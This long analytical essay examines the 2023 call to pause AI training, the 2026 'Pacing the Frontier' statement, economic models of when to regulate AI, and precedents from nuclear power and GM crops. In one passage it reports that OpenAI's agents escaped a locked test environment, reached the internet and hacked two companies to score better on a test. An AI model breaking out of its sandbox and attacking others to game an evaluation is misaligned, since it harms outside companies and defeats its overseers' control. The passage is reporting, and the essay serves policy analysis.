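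The first reply works only if the pause ends on time. The institute had asked for "at least" six months, and in the same set of answers it conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". It could not reassure people about China by pointing to a short pause if it needed a longer one to finish that work. Tegmark's argument does apply to a longer pause, but it is an untested prediction about the Chinese government.

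### The build-up of chips

Hassabis also feared that a pause could make AI more dangerous. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which engineers kept improving chips and data centres. When it ended, a gifted programmer in a garage would own a computer as powerful as a data centre, and the race would be open to anyone instead of involving a few leaders who know one another. AI researchers use the term "overhang" for computing power that accumulates while nobody may use it for training and then allows models to improve in a sudden jump.

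In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter and took the worry seriously for long pauses, but not for a six-month one. The arithmetic supports him, because the price of computation has historically halved every two or three years. At that rate, it falls by 11% to 16% in six months, while after ten years the same money buys 10 to 32 times as much computation. The labs were also buying more chips in 2023, so the jump after six months would have been somewhat bigger than the fall in price alone implies. Even so, Hassabis's example of a ten-year pause is twenty times as long as the minimum the signatories requested, and mainly shows why a pause needs an end date.

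### Too strict and too weak

Bailey also objected to the sentence about developing AI only when its effects "will be positive", which he read as requiring nearly perfect foresight. Like Cochrane, he thought people were poor forecasters. He preferred Altman's approach of releasing weaker systems and learning from what happens. Mowshowitz, though a supporter, feared that the standard came close to a ban, because no new technology with wide social effects could meet it.

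Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI people may in future have "only one shot". He and Bailey disagree about whether people could recover from the worst mistakes. Trial and error works well for a chatbot that invents legal cases, but badly for a system that nobody can switch off. The letter applied one standard to both kinds of risk, and that standard was far too strict for risks like the chatbot's.

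Other critics found the pause too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, refused to sign because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether. In *Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month version. Most people assumed that the labs would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

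In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio called the hope that companies would slow down "slim", but he compared the effort to climate policy, where a step is worth taking even if it falls short. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because ChatGPT's success had rewarded less careful competitors.

### The six months that followed

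By late September 2023, when the pause would have ended, no lab had announced one and no government had ordered one. Albergotti found that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. Musk, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. But Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, which fits Alexander's point that a pause might have interrupted very little.

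The labs made a modest start on safety rules. An outside group tested an early version of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, and according to *Coordinated Pausing*, Anthropic's Claude 2, which came out that summer, had similar testing. But each test covered only one company's model, and the signatories had asked for common rules and independent audits. Mowshowitz thought the GPT-4 test was little more than practice, because OpenAI released a substantially more capable model than the one the group had tested.

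The letter did much better as publicity. Tegmark credited it with Senate hearings and a new willingness among politicians to ask questions, though others were raising the alarm too and he had an obvious interest in the claim. In May, Hassabis and the heads of the other major labs except Meta signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis told Mallaby that he wanted to counter the idea that there was no risk.

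### If the labs had paused

The downside of a pause is that people would have received the benefits of AI later. At most, every model after GPT-4 would have arrived six months late, along with any medical research, software or tutoring it made possible. Mowshowitz expected a much smaller delay, because the labs could have spent the time collecting data and improving their methods, then trained a better model than they would have in the spring.

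That estimate assumes the labs would have restarted. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some nuclear plants in 2011 and ended up closing them all. The institute preferred the example of the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and went back to work. But the institute asked for a pause of "at least" six months and set a standard of proof that no lab could meet. An AI moratorium run by governments might therefore have become permanent, and McAfee's warning is most convincing on this point.

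A six-month pause would have been too short to pass major laws, at least in the United States. The labs could have drafted common safety rules, but they could have done that without stopping. Safety researchers would have had extra time when they had little use for it. One commenter whom Mowshowitz later quoted thought that pausing at GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. But the commenter also thought that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months "might decide how this goes". If that is true, an extra six months is worth far more in 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

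The better argument for pausing in 2023 was that it would give labs practice at stopping together. Mowshowitz thought the direct effects would be slight, but that labs would find it easier to pause again when it mattered. Nobody can say whether the practice would have gone well. If one lab had cheated, the others would have learned not to trust it.

On this evidence, the serious danger of a pause was that it would not end. If it had ended on time, it would probably have done little harm and little direct good.

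### Three years without a catastrophe

Since 2023 the labs have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and civilisation has survived. Whether this shows that the signatories were wrong depends on how large a risk they believed in.

Suppose that in March 2023 someone thought two views equally likely: that carrying on meant a 5% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026, and that it meant no chance at all. After those years pass safely, that person should lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to about 49%, because a 5% risk usually doesn't materialize. If the first view had instead put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, its probability should fall to 33%. The lack of a catastrophe therefore counts heavily against people who predicted one soon, but hardly at all against people who feared a small chance of one. Most of those whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not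 predict a catastrophe soon, and Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that the next model was unlikely to threaten humanity.

Recent accidents do not vindicate the call for a pause either. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". These are good reasons to worry now, but a six-month pause that began in March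 2023 would have ended almost three years before the breach, and would have helped only if the labs had used it to build something that lasted.

### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do most of the work of improving AI. They see a real risk that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

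| | The 2023 letter | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Develop tools that could slow automated AI research |
| When a slowdown starts | Immediately | Only if someone later decides on it |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | Not specified |
| Who should act | The labs, or governments if the labs do not | The US government, with other countries |
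| Who signed | Academics, entrepreneurs and members of the public | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The text had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei, who had refused to sign in 2023, signed this time, as did Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. By one count on the day of the launch, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

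The request is for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI "could do more harm than good", but signed because he would rather governments planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis. His comment appears in akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and wanted time to design a better one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts governments with technology this powerful.

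McAfee would have trouble rejecting this request, because it fits his call for governments to prepare to respond quickly. Unlike a statistical office, a tool for slowing AI carries the risk that a government may use it too soon or for the wrong reasons. The signatories do not describe the tools or say under what conditions governments should use them.

One possible trigger for a pause, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, is a test that finds sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause in that case. Hassabis now favours something similar. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wants labs to share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and to coordinate a slowdown if that body finds major risks. This would partly answer his own question about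 who does the monitoring, but a check before launch comes too late for agents that escape during a company's internal tests.

In September 2026 the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to agree on a framework for pacing themselves (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Two weeks later chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Some of the July signatories had already named antitrust law as an obstacle to slowing down together, and only a government can remove that obstacle.

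## What do economic models say about acting before harms are known?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to keep a choice open. Economists have tried to work out the value of keeping a choice open since at least 1974, mostly in studies of the environment, and since 2023 several have applied the idea to AI. Their models are useful because each side has to state its assumptions to use them, but governments can't use them to determine how dangerous AI is. Fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice.

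### Option value on both sides

Waiting has option value when a decision is hard to reverse. A government that puts off flooding a valley for a reservoir can still flood it next year, but it cannot bring the valley back afterward. The same reasoning applies to any technology that people cannot easily give up once they depend on it, and it is the main economic argument for delaying AI.

Rules can be hard to undo too. A power company that installs filters to comply with a new law does not get its money back if the law turns out to be pointless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example with both problems. A pollution policy costs $2 billion that cannot be recovered. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year. In ten years everyone will learn whether the yearly damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, and the two are equally likely.

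Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy, because it prevents $2.5 billion of expected damage. But a government that waits ten years will pay for the policy only if the damage turns out to be serious. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected costs and gives up $1.24 billion in expected benefits, so waiting is better by $87 million.

If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government could cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost. A rule that is cheap to cancel can therefore be worth adopting on evidence that would not justify a permanent one.

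More uncertainty is not in itself a reason to act. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage from between $10 and $30 to between $0 and $40, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The government would adopt the policy after bad news anyway, so the advantage of waiting depends on the money it saves after good news. This reasoning applies to damage that a government can still limit after ten years, but not to a disaster that leaves nobody to adopt the policy.

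Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, adds that politics can make a rule permanent even when the money can be recovered. For example, Congress has failed for decades to fix the American email law of 1986. According to Sims, the difficulty of undoing a policy often outweighs that of undoing environmental damage, though he re-examines this result for cases with a tipping point, beyond which the damage cannot be reversed. In climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when knowledge grows fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action.

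Option value therefore doesn't automatically support either side. Anyone who uses it to argue against AI rules has to show that a bad rule would be harder to reverse than the harm it was meant to prevent, and the opposite has to be shown to justify delaying AI.

### When should a sector adopt AI?

Most later models of AI regulation respond to the one in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Acemoglu, the laureate who signed the July statement, and Todd Lensman. The paper describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is harmful. If it is, a "disaster" reveals the harm at a random date. Some sectors can then switch back, while others are stuck and keep suffering damage. Secondary schools might be stuck, for example, if they had come to depend on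 chatbots before anyone found that chatbots harmed learning.

A planner who wants the best for society as a whole should let a sector switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The last column of the table gives the values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O | Quality of the old technology, which equals the sector's yearly output with it | 1 |
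| Q_N | Quality of the new technology | 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector, which produces αQ_N a year with it | 1 |
| μ | Believed chance that the new technology is harmful | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which harm comes to light, if the technology is harmful | 0.1 (ten years on average) |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| δ | Size of the damage, which comes to δQ_N a year | 1.5 |
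| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output counts for less | 5% |
| g_O | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 2% |
| g_N | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 3% or 4% |

The left side is the sector's gain this year from switching, and the right side is its expected loss. The product μλη is roughly the chance that harm comes to light within a year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck. A stuck sector gives up everything the old technology would have produced, and it also does more damage than its output is worth. Because δ is greater than α, the two minus signs cancel and the damage adds to the loss. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate minus the amount's growth rate gives the present value of all future amounts.

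In the example, switching gains the sector 0.2 a year. If the new technology grows at 3%, a stuck sector loses old output worth 1/0.03, or 33.3, and suffers a net loss of 0.6 a year, worth 0.6/0.02, or 30, for a total of 63.3. Multiplying the total by λ and η gives 3.17, so the sector should switch once 0.2 is greater than 3.17μ, or when μ, the believed chance of harm, is below about 6.3%. At 4% growth, the net loss is worth 60, and the sector should wait until the chance is below about 4.3%.

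The belief that the technology is harmful, μ, falls as long as no harm appears, because a harmful technology could have caused visible harm by then. In the model, it falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) a year, so the odds of harm shrink by roughly a tenth each year. A belief that starts at 20% takes about 13 years to reach 6.3% and about 17 years to reach 4.3%.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

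Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster can be worth adopting later. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it would if a better AI model also wrote more convincing disinformation. Faster improvement therefore makes it worse to be stuck with a technology that turns out to be harmful. Second, faster improvement puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of them.

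The waits of 13 and 17 years are based on the assumption that the new technology stays 20% better than the old one. But the gap would grow while society waited, and so would the gain from switching. With a growing gap, the waits fall to about nine years at 3% growth and ten at 4%, so the difference between the two growth rates hardly matters. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for this by proving a qualified version of their result, in which faster growth reduces adoption after some date, but the growing gap may outweigh that effect before then.

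The waits become much longer as growth approaches the discount rate. At 4.9% growth and a 5% discount rate, the example gives a wait of about 24 years even with a growing gap. The same effect appears in the paper's own illustration, which uses a 4% discount rate. Adoption across the whole economy takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%, because the model multiplies a stuck sector's net loss by 71 in the slower case and by 500 in the faster one. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, and the 20% starting belief is double the median risk of existential catastrophe from a survey of AI experts. The 60-year result is best read as showing that long delays are possible, not as a forecast of how long one should last.

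In the summary of the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster growth leads to slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the new technology's productivity. If damage in the worked example instead stayed at its initial level of 1.8 a year however productive the technology became, a stuck sector would eventually outgrow the damage. A sector should then switch once the chance of harm is below about 19% at 3% growth, or below about 24% at 4% growth. Faster growth would therefore favour faster adoption, and the wait would be a year at most.

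Faster learning also shortens the wait. If it took people one year on average, instead of ten, to discover that a technology is harmful, the wait at 3% growth and with a fixed gap would fall from 13 years to under four. This assumes that people can discover the harm without using the technology, which later critics dispute.

Even if every number in the example were right, a government would need a reason to interfere with companies' decisions. Acemoglu and Lensman's reason is that some of the damage falls on other people. Suppose that a firm bears damage of 1 for each unit of Q_N, while society as a whole bears 1.5. At 3% growth, the firm would switch once the chance of harm was below 12%. With a fixed gap, that takes about six years instead of 13. This is the kind of market failure that Cochrane complained the July signatories had not identified.

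A tax on using the new technology could correct the firm's decision if it equalled the expected damage that the firm ignores. But the government would have to know that damage for every sector. A single tax rate can't ensure that sectors adopt the technology in the right order, since firms in the most dangerous sectors may bear the least of the damage themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could instead ban use of the technology until a set date in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm, and leave the other sectors alone. They show that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation, provided the government knows which sectors are dangerous.

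### Gans and learning from use

Cochrane argues that people learn about a new technology's dangers by using it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models that argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He objects that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether everybody uses AI or nobody does, which he calls "lab learning". If harms appear only when people use AI, a government that delays adoption also delays finding out about them.

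Let I be the share of the economy that uses AI, from 0 to 1. Gans assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period is also I. If nobody finds any harm, the believed chance of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − I)/[μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses this form of the rule to compare competing research paths. Suppose that μ, the initial belief that AI is harmful, is 20%. If nobody uses AI, society learns nothing and the belief stays at 20%. If half the economy uses AI without harm, the belief falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the whole economy uses AI without harm, it falls to zero.

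Whether this justifies faster adoption depends on whether society can stop using AI later. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 in each if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Let μ be the chance that AI is harmful. Without learning, using AI is worthwhile only if μ is below 25%. With learning, full use in the first period brings an average net benefit of 1 − 4μ. If AI then proves harmless, which has a chance of 1 − μ, continued use adds 0.9. If it proves harmful, society stops using it. The total is positive as long as μ is below about 39%. The next table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period under these assumptions.

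| Believed chance of harm | Society cannot learn | It learns from use and can stop | It learns from use but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | About 69% |
| 26% | None | All | About 47% |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At 26%, society expects a small loss from using AI in the first period and accepts that loss in order to learn more. If it could never stop using AI, it would still try it, but in only about half of the economy. At 20%, someone who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere becomes more cautious if adoption is permanent. Gans's model therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman's about optimists who face an irreversible choice. The two models differ most on reversible uses, and on people who are slightly too pessimistic to adopt AI without learning more.

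Gans accepts that lab experiments can reveal the effects of some products, as they do for medicines. He expects them to work less well where AI changes how people behave. An experiment might show that chatbots make homework easier to fake, but miss the new ways of studying that pupils and teachers develop later. A short trial could also miss the harm done by a new social media algorithm.

He also favours preparing for harm, for instance by spending on social security, education and cybersecurity. McAfee could accept most of this as a way to "respond quickly". But in the model, such preparations can reduce the need to rush AI into use to learn about its harms, since society has less reason to find out early about a harm it can already cope with.

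In Gans's model, full use of a technology reveals the truth about its harms within a single period, so learning is easier than it usually is in practice. Some harms take years to appear however many people use a technology. If chatbots damage children's reading, giving them to every school at once might not reveal the problem much sooner than giving them to a tenth of schools, and it would expose ten times as many children. The smaller rollout would also make the effect easier to measure, because the other schools could serve as a comparison.

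### Learning with limited use

More recent models cover ways to learn from use without exposing everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study beta tests, in which a developer first releases a product to a small group, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave. A larger test is more likely to produce information, and a large enough test always does. Developers have some reason to run these tests voluntarily, because they too want to avoid releasing a product that fails. But in the model they do not test as society would want, because they are more optimistic than everyone else about harm to others.

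A tax cannot fully solve this, because the regulator does not know how optimistic each developer is. A developer that pays only for the damage that occurs still decides how much to test based on its own optimistic forecast. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system to everyone at once or must test it on a group of a specified size. After a test, the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

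This is a licensing regime designed to produce evidence. Financial regulators already use something like it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started a scheme in 2015 that lets firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. But the model assumes that a developer can withdraw the system after the first stage. A company can realistically withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

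In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people as learning about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. They show that a regulator who does not know how much a company has learned can do well by capping how far the technology may expand in each period. The cap rises or stays the same as evidence arrives, and companies may expand more slowly than it allows.

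A company may know things that the regulator doesn't, but it also gains more than society does from success or suffers less from harm. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news, and society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore needs to restrain only companies that want to go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result across all the ways a company might learn. Under the conditions of their model, it is also the only policy with this property that the regulator would never later want to abandon.

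They do not say how low the cap should be for AI. They call the 2023 request for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a lot. That judgement does not follow from the theory, which supports a limit that changes with the evidence but does not establish whether the limit should have slowed anyone in 2023.

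Some companies will delay committing to an AI system for reasons unrelated to safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines firms that expect better AI soon and would find it hard to switch systems. The faster they expect AI to improve, the more reason they have to run a small trial now and commit later. A government could learn from those trials without ordering anyone to wait, but the firms will commit when doing so is profitable, whether or not anyone has checked for harm to other people.

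### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Gans's assumptions fit job loss best. Researchers can't test in a laboratory how millions of employers and workers will respond to a new technology, so most of the evidence has to come from its use. A company can usually reverse a decision to replace its staff by hiring again, but a worker who loses a career at 50 may never get it back. These conditions favour trying AI in some occupations or regions first, while collecting good statistics, over delaying it everywhere or rushing it. Damage probably grows with AI's abilities, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but so does the output that a government could tax to compensate people who lose out.

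Misuse by criminals is harder to classify. Experts can learn about some of the risk without public use, by testing in a laboratory whether a model will write a working cyberattack. They cannot test how many criminals will use it for that or how well victims will defend themselves. A developer can cut off a criminal who uses its model through an online service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. The potential damage rises with a model's ability, though better models also help defenders. Laboratory testing and caution therefore make most sense before a company releases the weights of a model with dangerous skills, while Gans's approach is more reasonable for a service that keeps logs and can be shut off.

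Learning by use works worst for loss of control over AI, because the first clear evidence of the danger might be the catastrophe itself. A model of sector-by-sector adoption also fits this risk badly, because keeping AI out of schools and hospitals does little good if the danger arises inside a developer's own computers, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. Gans mostly sets catastrophic risk aside and focuses on harms like those of earlier information technology.

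Acemoglu and Lensman's formula sets a strict condition for adopting AI when the possible harm is extreme. If damage in their worked example were 100 times Q_N instead of 1.5 times, and no sector could ever switch back, the chance of harm at 3% growth would have to fall below about 0.03% before a sector should adopt AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a seemingly negligible risk of extinction, particularly if the planner cares a lot about the future and AI makes the economy grow fast. These results depend almost entirely on how bad extinction would be, so they give little guidance about whether a particular rule would prevent it.

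Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the danger more directly. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans who wrote about learning from use.) He considers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Some of the danger comes with each month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. If all the danger came from time in use and every model were equally dangerous, slower development would increase the total risk because people would be exposed for longer. Delay helps when safety researchers use the extra time to make later models less dangerous.

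In Li Gan's main scenario, three competing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power each lab used to make AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. No lab would slow down that much alone, since each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk it creates. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the scenario shows why a common rule could matter but does not establish how large the danger is.

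### When the regulator makes mistakes

Most of these models assume a regulator who wants the best for society and knows roughly how the technology works. A well-meaning regulator who lacks this knowledge can still promise too much. In a second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises that the risk of losing control of AI will stay below about 1% a month, and also that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. The regulator has to make both promises before knowing how productive safety research will be.

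In the scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times too dangerous to meet the first promise without new safety knowledge. Producing that knowledge takes at least 17 months, even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. The second promise allows 30 months in total, which leaves some room for error. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy and would have to accept more danger or more delay, probably during a crisis. A better estimate of how productive safety research is would be valuable before anyone writes such a rule.

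A regulator may also know what to do but lack the power to do it. In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, agrees with Gans that governments learn about AI mostly from its use. But he points out that the industry grows while they learn, and that a larger industry has more money, more employees who vote and more influence over politicians. A use of AI that a government could easily reverse today may become politically impossible to reverse. Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group, and cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections.

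Critics of early rules usually argue that companies will capture the process and write the rules themselves, but Callander fears that companies will be more able to do this later. He suggests that legislators give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry gets stronger, though he admits that the industry might capture the agency too. His argument is weaker if the largest AI companies already have most of the influence they will ever have, because the government would then gain little by acting early.

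Companies also know more about the dangers of their own products than regulators do. In earlier work with Hongyi Li, Callander found that a regulator has trouble getting this information out of firms that hope to profit from AI, and that more competition makes it harder. But he also hopes that a divided industry would reveal more, because rival companies would lobby against one another, so it is not obvious whether a regulator should prefer one large AI company or many small ones.

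The first companies in a market may also lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach and keep out competitors with a better one. Callander presents this as a danger of letting the industry grow, but an early law could give those companies their first opportunity to do this. So a government that takes his advice and sets up an agency soon would do better not to have it choose detailed standards right away.

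## What does the history of other technologies show about early and late rules?

Nobody has measured most of the inputs to economic models of AI regulation, so both sides also argue from precedent. Critics of early rules cite nuclear power, genetically modified crops and an American law on home taping. Supporters of early rules cite leaded petrol, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and social media. Several of these cases support the other side's argument, or neither side's.

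### Nuclear power

In an essay quoted by Sooran, Cochrane blames regulators in the 1970s for killing nuclear power over fears of small doses of radiation. American costs did soar. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars and before interest. By the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, and costs eventually reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

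Pielke puts most weight on new safety requirements that regulators applied to half-built plants. Federal guides on design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants completed earlier. Pielke overstates the effect of regulation by attributing this whole difference to it. Slow and troubled projects were more likely than quick ones to be unfinished in 1979, and some utilities stretched out construction because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

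Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Regulation caused only part of that 72%. New safety rules created much of the extra engineering work, but so did poor planning and designs that kept changing. Construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, or because crews got in one another's way.

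Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff slowing the work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and development, including a new design, and the rest from builders' declining performance. Some of the design changes also served safety, so regulation as a whole may account for more than 30% of the increase. But the direct cost of this building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and the costs of other parts may have changed for different reasons.

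Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) give a lower estimate in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They modelled two American plants entering service in 1987, one well run and one typical. They attribute 40.6% of the $1.31 billion difference in cost to design and management, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and the rest to equipment suppliers. These shares depend on assumptions about how competent each firm was. The comparison also leaves out any cost that the rules added to both plants, so it can't show how much cheaper either would have been under the rules of 1965.

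Even a precise figure for the cost of nuclear regulation would not show whether the regulation was worthwhile. The Cato Institute, which is generally skeptical of regulation, calls this unknown in an article on nuclear energy and carbon taxes. It accepts that some rules followed real accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Any benefits of the rules have to be weighed against the deaths from coal smoke that more reactors would have prevented. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) puts these deaths at probably hundreds of thousands.

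Other countries' experience shows that costs didn't have to rise so much. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases in many of them, and some declines. South Korea cut its cost per kilowatt by about half between reactors begun in 1972 and 1997, largely by building the same design repeatedly. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) replied that Lovering and her colleagues had chosen their data selectively and should have counted interest, which adds up when construction is slow. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea.

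Cochrane told Bourne that he found it very hard to think of a case where a government had steered a new technology and got the innovation going. If the Korean figures are roughly right, South Korea's reactors are evidence against this, because they came from a state-owned company following a state plan.

Nuclear power is also a poor example of rules that came too early, because the US Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954 and the most expensive requirements arrived in the 1970s, when dozens of plants were running or half built. Regulators wrote rules as they learned, much as Cochrane recommends, but they applied the new rules to these plants. Pielke wants a law that would forbid design changes during construction unless regulators found a substantial hazard. A May 2025 executive order directed the regulator to set clearer limits on such changes. *Nuclear power's new rule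 book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the whole American licensing system was being rewritten by January 2026.

### Genetically modified crops

European law on genetically modified (GM) crops came early. The first directive on releasing GM organisms dates from 1990, four years before the first GM food went on sale in the United States. The European Union then approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, a delay that a World Trade Organization panel later found unlawful. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is grown in Spain.

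Cochrane calls this "essentially" a ban on GM foods, although Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. Farmers probably lost some yield and profit. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so these averages don't apply directly to France. The law also wasn't the only obstacle. Madriz Sørensen (2026), in *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques*, describes approval as slow and costly but adds that GM products had little market acceptance in Europe.

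Cochrane wrongly claims that rice enriched with vitamin A "has saved the eyesight of millions". No country allowed farmers to grow it until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court withdrew the permit in 2024. The rice may still save many people's sight, but many others may have lost theirs because of the delay.

The clearest fault in the European law was its definition, which covered plants according to how breeders made them. The GM rules exempted plants whose genes breeders had altered at random with radiation or chemicals, but covered plants with a single precise change made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists described CRISPR in 2012, and in 2018 the EU's highest court confirmed that the old rules applied to gene-edited plants.

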